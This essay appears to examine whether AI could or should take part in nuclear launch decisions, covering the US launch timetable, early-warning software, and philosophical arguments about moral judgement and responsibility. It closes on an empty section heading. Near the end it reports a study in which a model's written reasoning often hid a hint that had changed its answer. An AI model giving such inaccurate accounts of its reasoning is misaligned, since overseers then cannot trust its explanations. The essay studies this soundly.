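# Human judgement and meaningful human control in decisions to use nuclear weapons

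## How is a decision to use nuclear weapons made, and where do machines enter it?

Nine states possess nuclear weapons, and in each of them a very small number of people can order their use. Those people have relied on machines since the early Cold War. Radars and satellites detect signs of an attack, computers sort the signals, and radio networks carry orders to the crews. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through the armed forces has reopened the question of how much of this work machines should do. A common answer is that people must make the decision itself, because it requires moral judgement, which means weighing reasons about what ought to be done in a particular case, and some feeling for what the weapons do to the people they hit. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, makes a strong version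 of this claim, listing emotional awareness and moral judgement among the human capacities that machines cannot replicate. The claim is associated with the doctrine of meaningful human control, which requires that people have the understanding, time and power to determine a use of force and answer for it, beyond formally approving it.

Whether the doctrine is realistic depends a good deal on what the people involved do, in what order, and how many minutes they have.

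### The American sequence

The American procedure is the best documented. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs US legislators, the president alone may authorise the use of nuclear weapons and does not need the agreement of Congress or the generals. Senior officers may advise the president but must then pass the order on. Military law requires them to obey only legal orders, but the Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

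Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and orders it. In the United States, everything the president learns about an attack, and every nuclear order he gives, passes through NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American NC3 has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a projection that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

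*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute how this system would respond to a Russian missile attack. The timetable is an unofficial reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based missile.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust plume and transmits the data to the warning centres | 1 minute |
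| 1–4 | Warning teams at NORAD (the joint US-Canadian aerospace command) and at Strategic Command (which runs US nuclear forces) assess the data and report no, medium or high confidence in a threat | 3 minutes |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial his advisers into an emergency conference | 5 minutes |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options and their expected casualties, and recommends one | 1 minute |
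| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and the warning teams confirm the attack | 5 minutes |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, with updates from the briefers | 7 minutes |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option to the Pentagon war room and proves his identity with a code | 30 seconds |
| 18–20 | The war room formats and sends the launch order | 2 minutes |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order against codes in their possession, then target and unlock the missiles | 2 minutes |
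| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | 5 minutes |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States | |

The president's part of the process takes about seven minutes. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) gives a shorter time for some high-threat situations, with a 30-second briefing followed by six minutes or less to decide. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of under ten minutes. These figures are consistent but may not be independent, since an earlier Congressional Research Service briefing (2024) relies on Blair for its launch times.

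Blair's timetable assumes an intercontinental missile, which takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in 15 minutes, while the president would still be deliberating under that timetable. If the launch itself takes at least five minutes, as an account in War on the Rocks says, at most ten remain to detect the attack, assess it, brief the president, choose a response and transmit the order.

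Key advisers may also miss the conference. Blair reports that in exercises and in real incidents over the preceding decade, several involving North Korean missiles, notification often failed to reach them in time. On some occasions none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Advisers who do join listen in silence unless the president asks for their views.

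Nobody can reverse the order once the missiles have launched. Submarines would fire about 15 minutes after the president's order, and bombers would take about eight hours to come within range of their targets.

The same procedure, built to let a president answer an attack within minutes, also applies when a president wants to use nuclear weapons first. In that case there can be far more time to decide, and deliberation might run for days, with repeated briefings and forces moving to higher readiness. But a president could also start a war within minutes. American law sets no barrier to first use beyond the laws of armed conflict, and Blair calculated that as many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of an order that nobody had the power to veto.

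Other nuclear-armed states publish much less. The prime minister decides in the United Kingdom, and the president decides in France. Russia's president also holds the authority, but the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have their own command terminals, and outsiders disagree about whether he could act without these two officials. In China, the top party leadership appears to decide, acting through the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. India and Pakistan assign the decision to committees under their prime ministers, and Pakistan's committee includes the military chiefs.

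### Launch on warning and the two-sensor rule

The American timetable is so tight because the United States keeps the option of launch on warning, which means retaliating after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. The Pentagon calls this "launch under attack". According to War on the Rocks, American planners adopted the posture in 1979, when they feared that thousands of Soviet warheads might destroy the Minuteman silos and the command posts before anyone could respond. The United States kept the posture after the Cold War ended.

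Silos are in known, fixed locations, so a president who waits may lose the missiles in them. Submarines at sea are much harder to find and can wait months for orders. The case for haste therefore rests on the silos and on the command system, which an attacker might cripple early. Blair concluded that the United States should scrap both the silo-based missiles and launch on warning. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that planners had built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Defenders of the posture, whose case the Congressional Research Service also reports, answer that a president who has the option to launch promptly does not have to use it. They add that a president can wait for better information and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack in the present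 political climate. They are right about the formal rules, but Blair objected that in practice officers were drilled to expect an immediate order, and that exercises still pressed the president for one after President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning.

The main technical protection against a mistake is a rule the Pentagon calls "dual phenomenology". Before the warning system reports an attack, it should have evidence from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar. For example, a glint of sunlight that triggers a false alarm in an infrared sensor will not also produce a radar echo.

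A partly declassified instruction from 2011 shows how Strategic Command thought about such errors, though the command may since have replaced it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) explains that the instruction divides warning into detection (picking out a launch from noise such as the aurora or solar glare), discrimination (working out whether the launch threatens the United States or its interests) and notification (passing the result to command centres). Each task has a rate of false reports that operators can adjust but never bring to zero. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because troops need the seconds to take cover. For a strategic attack, the instruction leaves "little room for error". People must choose these settings long before any crisis, by judging which mistake would be worse.

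The timetable limits how much the rule can help. On Blair's reconstruction, satellite data alone can be enough for the president to be called, and the radars report between minute 10 and minute 15, after he has heard his options. If they confirm the satellite warning at minute 15, he has two minutes left. Even when both kinds of sensor agree, they can establish only that missiles are in flight. Agahi (2026) adds in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that judging whether a launch is a real threat requires understanding the political and military situation.

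The Pentagon assessed in December 2025 that China has large radars and infrared satellites that would let it strike back before an enemy's first warheads explode, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. Whatever safeguards China has, its leaders would now face the same kind of time pressure as those in Washington and Moscow.

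### Informing, deciding, executing

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The wording separates three stages. Informing means preparing the assessment and the options, deciding means choosing among them, and executing means carrying out the order. In the table above, the first ten minutes are informing and everything after minute 17 is executing. The president decides between those stages, but informing continues during that time as radar reports and briefers' updates reach him.

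Informing the decision also begins years earlier. Staff prepare war plans in peacetime, and a military aide carries them near the president in a satchel called the "football". Under time pressure, the president will most likely pick one of these plans, so anyone or anything that helps to write them shapes the options the president chooses from.

Military writers describe the human role at each stage by its place in a "loop". With a person in the loop, the system cannot act until that person approves. With a person on the loop, it acts unless the person stops it. With people out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. The terms apply to one function at a time, so the same chain of command can contain all three. A satellite transmits its detection to the warning centres with nobody in the loop. Launch crews are in the loop, because the missiles do not launch until the crews have checked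 the codes and turned the order into a launch signal. Soviet engineers went furthest in reducing the human role in execution with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after the leadership's death.

A promise to keep a human in the loop can therefore hold for the decision itself while leaving open how much machines do to inform it. Chris McGuire, who worked on the question in the White House in 2021, defends that arrangement in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because he expects AI to greatly benefit early warning and detection. In his view, only the initial decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. Once a nuclear war is under way, he expects people to delegate many decisions to machines, possibly including some about further nuclear use.

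### What kind of software, and where

"AI" covers techniques that fail in different ways. The simplest is rule-based automation, in which engineers write down in advance what the program does under each condition. Nuclear forces have used it for decades. In an example from the 2011 instruction, sensors send each report by a fast channel and again by a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software at the receiving end deletes the second copy. Engineers can read and test such rules, but they may not have foreseen every case.

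Machine learning does not rely on written rules. Developers give a program many examples, and it adjusts its settings until it sorts them correctly. It can pick up patterns that engineers would not have thought to specify, but its developers may be unable to explain a particular result. It can also go wrong on inputs unlike its examples, and nobody has recordings of a large nuclear missile attack to train it on.

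A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on text that interprets and produces language, including advice and plans. It could summarise intelligence or draft options. An experienced operator might notice that a faulty radar track looks odd, but a language model's mistakes may be harder to spot because they are written in fluent prose.

Of these techniques, only conventional automation is well documented in nuclear warning. Agahi describes the present American systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the results. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026), much of the older equipment is analogue, and the current replacement programme will make it digital. This makes newer software easier to add, but it is not evidence that anyone has added it.

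Machine learning is in development for the warning stage. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was working on software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, to reduce false tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, was still inviting bids for a more ambitious tool. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the Unit wants it to merge satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into alerts with a confidence score, within five seconds of receiving the data. The alerts are to support work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or with neither. The project concerns space and missile threats in general, and the Unit has not said that nuclear commanders would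 use it. Its output could plausibly reach them, though, because some of the same radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning.

Other uses have only been proposed. Agahi suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and scanning sensor readings for signs of a faulty instrument. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director on the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that AI might recommend options to a president during a nuclear war, for instance by working out which targets other strikes had already destroyed.

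General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command until 2025, said that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the tasks of the current modernisation, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. Correll has also warned that adversaries' use of AI may shorten the time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. In these statements, neither commander identified a particular AI system in use in NC3.

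Vaddi argues that accelerating analysis would give the president longer to think, but Blair's timetable suggests that the time saved in early warning would be modest. The assessment that software might speed up takes about three minutes. The rest of the time before the president chooses is spent on telephone calls, waiting for the missiles to come within radar range, and the deliberation that faster analysis is meant to extend.

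Outside observers disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan himself quotes, unless "directly" is read narrowly. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts, government documents and commanders' remarks that AI is entering the systems that predict a nuclear launch and identify what to disable to prevent it. The article's evidence is circumstantial, and the Pentagon has not confirmed its conclusion. Outsiders know even less about other countries. Vaddi calls the integration of AI into the American and Chinese militaries a well-kept secret.

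In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged in War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some of them, such as the cyber defence of NC3, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. It had already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

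This is only partly reassuring, since intelligence analysis also informs nuclear decisions. Shanahan worries most about this indirect route. An analyst outside the nuclear system might use a language model to draft an assessment, a colleague might include the draft in a broader one, and the president's advisers might rely on the result without knowing that AI had contributed to it. He considers today's models too brittle and opaque for that work, and wants national security leaders to require disclosure of any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

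## Why should the decision need moral judgement, and can a machine supply it?

Shanahan's claim that machines cannot replicate moral judgement could mean that today's software is not good enough, in which case better software may one day refute it. It could also mean that a machine's output would be the wrong kind of decision however good it was. People who want humans to keep making nuclear decisions often rely on both claims without separating them. Their four main arguments concern the difference between judgement and calculation, people's reasons for killing, the need for someone to answer for the deaths, and the danger of purely rational deterrence.

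### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, one of the first conversational programs, in the 1960s and was troubled that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers can perform them. He held that calculation applies a procedure to a problem somebody has already put into a definite form, while grave decisions about other people require wisdom, which a person acquires by growing up and living among others. Because a computer has no such life, he argued, people should not hand it those decisions. He gave the example of the Vietnam War, where he said officers with no idea how their programs worked had let computers in effect choose which hamlets to bomb.

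Weizenbaum stated a weaker and a stronger version of the conclusion. The weaker version is that nobody *now* knows how to make a computer wise, which leaves open the possibility that somebody will. The stronger version is that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar line in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do, including those that learn from data, "reckoning", and kept "judgement" for deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and fits the situation. A system that judges must treat its data as being about a real world that may differ from the data, and it must care about the difference. For example, a warning computer can report with high confidence that missiles are in flight, but it has nothing at stake in whether they are. Smith doubted that current methods would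 lead to judgement, but he did not rule out that a machine could someday have it.

*AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, describes an imaginary system called Prometheus that recommends that the president fire a tactical nuclear weapon under the sea as a demonstration. Prometheus puts the strike's deterrent effectiveness at 73.7%, the risk of escalation at 14.2% and civilian deaths at zero. Even if these numbers are right, the president still has to decide whether she may take a one-in-seven risk of escalation on behalf of everyone it would affect, and whether to break a restraint on using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945.

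A critic can answer that these are only further inputs, which a machine could include if someone told it how much weight to give each one. This is true, but in a case without precedent, choosing the weights is most of the decision. The critic does have support from a respectable tradition, game theory. Amadae's *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* opens with a definition from that field on which behaving rationally is essentially running an algorithm. If a good decision required nothing more, a machine could in principle make the president's choice as well as the president could. Weizenbaum and Smith argue that it does require more, but neither offers a test for whether a machine has what else is needed.

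### Acting for moral reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that choose whom to attack. One is close to Weizenbaum's. They argue that nobody can write morality down as a complete set of rules, because every rule meets cases its author did not foresee and deciding whether a rule applies takes judgement. They also argue that machines can only follow such rules, and conclude that machines cannot exercise moral judgement, although they may imitate it.

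The first premise, that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules, has support from rival schools of ethics. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that hardly any rule of conduct could do without exceptions, and modern Kantians also leave a good deal to judgement. The second premise, that a machine can only follow rules it is given, is harder to defend now, because large language models learn from examples, roughly as children learn right from wrong. The result is still a computation, but the failure of moral rulebooks no longer shows that a machine cannot learn what they leave out.

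Purves and colleagues raise another objection, which would apply even if a machine never chose a wrong target. They imagine two soldiers who kill only people whom the laws of war allow them to kill. One is a sociopath unmoved by moral considerations, and the other is a racist who joined the army to kill members of a group he hates. Most people would object to a policy of sending such soldiers to war, even if the same people would have died anyway. Purves and colleagues infer that whether someone kills rightly depends partly on their reasons. To act for a reason, one must take something to be a reason, which requires beliefs or similar attitudes. The machines they have in mind lack such attitudes and so would kill without any moral reason, even when they killed legitimate targets.

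Purves and colleagues hold that machines' lack of moral reasons for what they do always counts against letting them decide about killing, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if machines made far fewer moral mistakes than soldiers. This qualification is important for nuclear weapons because so many people could die. If an automated system reliably prevented a launch that people would have ordered by mistake, it would be hard to reject the system for having no moral reason for what it did.

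Having a human make the decision guarantees only that someone could act for the right reasons, not that they will. A president might order a strike out of revenge or fear of looking weak, and he would then fail the same test as the racist soldier.

### Someone to answer for it

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can take responsibility for the deaths in it. He bases this on what a country at war owes to the people it kills. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility, he says, treats them like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. The laws of war also depend on somebody being responsible, because a court cannot try a war crime without a defendant.

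He then imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI system, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers designed it to make its own choices, so they can fairly deny having made this one. The commander who sent it could not predict what it would do. That leaves the machine, which nobody can meaningfully punish. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible because nobody chose or could foresee what the machine did. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically produces such gaps.

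Critics have challenged several parts of the argument. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers have good reason to build military robots that can interpret and respond to blame, since robots will make errors and should improve. A nuclear command system cannot learn much from being blamed after its first error, even if this reasoning holds for patrol robots.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would ensure that someone had to resign or stand trial. Sparrow's defender can reply that agreeing to take the punishment does not make a person guilty of what he could not foresee.

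Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, thinks Sparrow's puzzle about responsibility is incoherent because it treats the machine as independent enough that its makers are not to blame, but not independent enough to be blamed itself. If the machine makes real decisions, it is an agent and can bear responsibility for them. If it does not, the decisions belong to the people and institutions that built and deployed it, as in any other complicated project.

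For a system of automated nuclear retaliation, Robillard's second option looks right. Whoever turned on a machine that fired at fixed targets when it detected nuclear explosions would know roughly whom it would kill and under what conditions, and could answer for the result much as a soldier answers for a mine he has laid. The gap is more likely to arise at the informing stage. Suppose a learned system misreads sensor data, analysts who cannot check its assessment pass it on, and a president who reasonably believes it orders a strike. Nobody may deserve the blame, even though a person made the decision. This is why theorists of meaningful human control ask whether they can trace an outcome to somebody who understood the system.

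Sparrow also says that weapons of mass destruction already fail his condition, because when people use them, nobody takes responsibility for who in particular lives or dies. Most people who use his argument overlook this. His later paper, *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016), put more weight on the attitude that a method of killing expresses towards its victims. Jenkins and Purves replied in their own *Robots and Respect* (2016) that autonomous weapons do not differ on this point from weapons that armies already accept. Their reply is hard to reject for nuclear weapons, because it is not clear how targeting a city shows its inhabitants more respect when a person rather than a program selects it.

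A separate argument is that a machine holds no political office and so lacks the authority to make a nuclear decision. Such a decision commits a whole country, perhaps to its destruction, and only someone the country has authorised has the standing to make it. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former American nuclear war planner calls replacing the human decision "a surrender of sovereignty" and insists that a named person remain accountable. General Cotton likewise told the Senate that AI would stay subordinate to "the authority and accountability vested in humans", as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*.

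However, a legislature could authorise an automatic response by law, after a longer debate than any president will have time for. It would be authorising a policy without knowing the circumstances in which the machine would apply it. Whether that is worse than giving one person seven minutes to decide is mainly a constitutional question. The argument from authority is also weaker in states where the public did not choose the leader, and it offers no justification to the people the warheads would hit, who authorised neither the leader nor the machine.

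Accountability may also be of little use after a nuclear war, since there might be no court or electorate left to enforce it. Its practical value probably comes before the decision, because a leader who expects to answer for it has a reason to ask more questions first.

### Orlando's case for human error

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in the United States, published "Salvific User Error: A Classical Take on AI and Nuclear Deterrence" in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, in 2026. According to a long summary by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, he draws on the early strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling to argue that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, all of which depend on people. AI could speed up the analysis and the decision, and so increase the risk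 that nobody stops to reconsider. In past false alarms, people avoided disaster because something seemed wrong to them and they departed from procedure, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Orlando concludes that doubt, fear and caution, which look like defects in purely rational terms, have helped to keep deterrence stable. He would use AI for intelligence, data analysis and making systems more reliable, but not for the decision to launch.

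Most of Orlando's evidence, though, concerns judgement about facts. By his account, Petrov doubted the alarm because a serious first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. That is a good inference with no moral premise. It supports keeping people who understand the military situation in the chain of command, but it leaves open whether moral judgement played any part in Petrov's decision. Departures from procedure can also go wrong. An officer who ignores a genuine safeguard because he feels sure of an attack is also a user in error, and an argument for human error has to account for such cases.

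Schelling's work is also hard to use in support of human control, because on his view some loss of that control is what makes a nuclear threat work. Weiner (2023) quotes his explanation of the famous "threat that leaves something to chance", in which "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control". Once both superpowers could destroy each other, it was hard to believe that either would deliberately start a nuclear war. Weiner explains that the threat became credible again because leaders might be less than rational or might lose control of events.

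Orlando seems to accept part of this. RTVI quotes him as expecting that nuclear rivals may eventually let AI make launch decisions, whatever they promise, and that attackers will hesitate if they suspect retaliation would be automatic and free of conscience. He calls this a modified "madman theory", after the idea that a leader who appears irrational makes his threats more believable. But RTVI also reports that he concludes automation would not make nuclear powers more secure. The two statements are consistent only if he thinks the extra risk of catastrophe cancels the deterrent benefit.

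A more basic objection is that armed forces deliberately limit how much judgement their members use. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. A launch crew is supposed to carry out any properly coded order, rather as a machine would. People also make some decisions in advance, as standing instructions. Every British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government, and a letter's author may be dead by the time a commander reads it.

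Defenders of human judgement can reply that a person who receives standing orders can still notice that the situation is not the one their author had in mind. A submarine commander can wait, or spend another day listening for signs that the government survives. This distinguishes him from a fixed program, but only to the extent that the service leaves him free to act on his judgement, and Hering's case suggests that the American system left its crews little freedom. The reply also depends on the limits of present machines.

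### Which claims could better machines refute?

The arguments therefore contain several claims with different prospects.

| Claim | Could a better machine refute it? |
|---|---|
| Written rules cannot capture morality, so programs cannot judge | Largely. Systems that learn from examples do not need a complete rulebook |
| AI copes badly with new situations and cannot explain its choices | Yes, by doing both reliably |
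| A computer does not care whether it is right | Only if it had something at stake, and nobody has an agreed test for that |
| It is wrong to kill without moral reasons, even if the target is legitimate | Not by choosing targets better. The machine would need to hold something like beliefs and values |
| Someone must be able to answer for the deaths | Not by performing better. People could solve it by assigning responsibility, or the machine would have to be a responsible agent |
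| Only an authorised person may commit a country | No. The claim is about who holds an office |

Some of the evidence for the claims about AI's capabilities is already out of date. RTVI quotes Orlando as citing CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, as proof that a small departure from routine can defeat an AI system. But Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) that their image-recognition software solved all the Google puzzles they gave it. Orlando also cites GPT-4's failure to explain its own thinking, and that model dates from 2023.

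Studies of moral judgement in language models have more mixed results. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for advice on 50 dilemmas from the New York Times column "The Ethicist". American participants rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the columnist's. This is some evidence that language models can say something sensible about a moral problem. But the participants rated how good the advice seemed to them, and fluent writing probably raised their ratings.

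Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for faults that such ratings would miss. They gave several models and representative samples of Americans the same dilemmas and varied the wording. The models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so they reversed their advice when the researchers reversed the question, for instance by asking whether to refrain from something instead of whether to do it. People did not show this bias towards "no". The researchers traced both biases to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

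The models' preference for inaction would be unreliable in a nuclear adviser, however welcome it might sound, because the "no" depended on how the question was phrased. An adviser who says "no" to both "Should we retaliate?" and "Should we hold back?" is of no use to a president, and staff in a crisis would not have time to try the question several ways. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may well be steadier, but general progress does not guarantee it. In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) scored models' reasoning about a thousand moral scenarios against criteria that philosophers had written, and found that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics and coding predicted its score well.

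A model's stated reasons can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. So a printed explanation, however humane, is weak evidence that a model chose for moral reasons. People, including presidents, also give false accounts of their motives, but a president's colleagues have usually known him for years and so have more than his stated reasons to judge by.

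In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that make them right). They argue that existing tests mostly measure performance, and that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training text without understanding it. They think better experiments could help, for example by changing morally irrelevant details and seeing whether the answer changes. If they are right, evidence can partly test the claim that machines lack moral reasons, although Purves and colleagues would still ask whether a system that passed every such test had any attitudes.

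None of these experiments closely resembles a decision about nuclear use. Such a decision has no agreed right answers to score a model against, and a wrong answer in the laboratory harms no one. But the studies do show that it is risky to base the case for human control on the poor quality of machine advice, because models already give advice that people find good, and the faults that researchers have measured may be fixable.

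### Does deterrence need a leader who would not judge?

Deterrence casts some doubt on an assumption in the arguments so far, that a leader with sound moral judgement is the right person to control the weapons. A threat to retaliate is meant to prevent an attack. If the attack comes anyway, killing millions of people in the attacking country may save nobody. A leader with sound judgement might then refuse to retaliate, and an enemy who expected this would have less to fear.

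In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a situation in which only a sincere intention to retaliate is likely to prevent a terrible and unjust attack, but retaliating would be wrong if the attack came. It seems right to form the intention, since it will probably save a great many lives and probably never lead to any killing. But most people also accept that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows would be wrong. One of these convictions must be mistaken, and Kavka thought it was the second.

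Kavka also argued that a rational and morally good leader may be unable to intend to retaliate, because he knows that when the time came he would have every reason not to. He later illustrated this with a puzzle about a toxin. A billionaire offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her ill for a day. She will have the money before she needs to drink anything, so she will have no reason to drink. Because she knows this at midnight, she cannot sincerely intend to drink it. In the nuclear case, Kavka concluded, a good leader might have to corrupt himself into someone who would retaliate.

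With automation, the leader himself doesn't have to change, because a machine can carry out the threat for him. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective by letting leaders give up the option of backing down. If they are right, human judgement at the last moment weakens the deterrent.

Whether a good leader needs to corrupt himself or build such a machine depends on how certain retaliation has to be. Chatham House describes near-certainty that an attacker will be punished or will fail as central to nuclear deterrence. If so, a leader who might show mercy weakens deterrence. On Schelling's account, a serious possibility of retaliation can be enough. An enemy can hardly be sure in advance that a leader whose cities are burning will show restraint, so the leader can keep his judgement, and even intend to use it,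 without inviting an attack.

A machine would not remove the moral problem, because whoever builds it intends it to kill under certain conditions and so makes the choice in advance. This has the advantage of letting the builder deliberate in peacetime for as long as they like. But they cannot examine the particular case, including whether the alarm is false.

John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez rejected Kavka's solution in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that a conditional intention to kill innocent people is itself wrong, whatever it prevents, and that the Western powers therefore had to give up their deterrents even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

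### What if no nuclear use is permissible?

If Finnis and his colleagues are right, no moral judgement can justify a nuclear strike on a city, and some opponents of nuclear weapons say the same of every use. International law comes close to prohibiting every use. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the Court found that the threat or use of these weapons would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks that do not distinguish civilians from combatants. But it could not decide whether the threat or use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake.

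The opinion does not bind states, and its exception covers the case that nuclear-armed governments most often give as their reason for having the weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph containing the exception, which passed only on the president's casting vote, but three of the seven who voted against it did so because they thought every use was unlawful. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans use and threats outright, but it binds only the states that have joined it, and no nuclear-armed state has.

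The demand for human moral judgement looks odd to someone who holds that every use of nuclear weapons is wrong. If the answer is always "no", a simple rule is enough, and following it takes no wisdom or feeling. Worse, talk of judgement and accountability may suggest that a strike is acceptable if the right person orders it after proper thought. Sparrow's remark about weapons of mass destruction is in line with this view, since a human signature on the order does not make anyone responsible for choosing which civilians die.

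Supporters of nuclear deterrence will answer that a known rule of never using the weapons would invite the attacks they are meant to prevent. They need the arguments for judgement because they need a decision-maker who can either approve or refuse a launch. Abolitionists need only someone who can refuse. They can still support human control as long as the weapons exist, because a president, an adviser or a launch officer may refuse a launch that a machine would carry out. But they have no reason to want a person at the stages where human involvement can only make a launch more likely, and they have a strong reason to want more people who can stop one.

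## What does emotion contribute to the decision, and what do AI systems lack?

A person who can stop a launch still needs a motive to do it, and many people who have worked with nuclear weapons expect that motive to come from emotion. Rob Maness, a retired US Air Force colonel who commanded a nuclear mission wing, wrote in Stars and Stripes that AI lacks empathy, "emotional resonance" and the sense of responsibility that keeps leaders grounded. This is the popular form of the claim, and it groups together abilities that can exist without one another.

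Recognising a feeling means working out what someone else feels, such as that an adversary's generals have put their forces on alert because they are frightened. A confidence trickster may do this well without caring about anyone. Having a feeling means being frightened or sorry oneself. Having something to lose is a fact about a person's situation. A president with grandchildren has a stake in avoiding nuclear war even when he feels nothing about it.

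Recognising emotions could help a leader predict what the other side will do, so it belongs mostly to the informing stage. Feeling them could affect how much weight the leader gives to the deaths when choosing. Having a stake in the outcome could give the leader a reason to check the evidence and give other people a reason to trust him with the decision. "Emotional understanding" can mean recognising feelings or having them, so people can easily answer a claim about one with evidence about the other.

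### The code in the volunteer's chest

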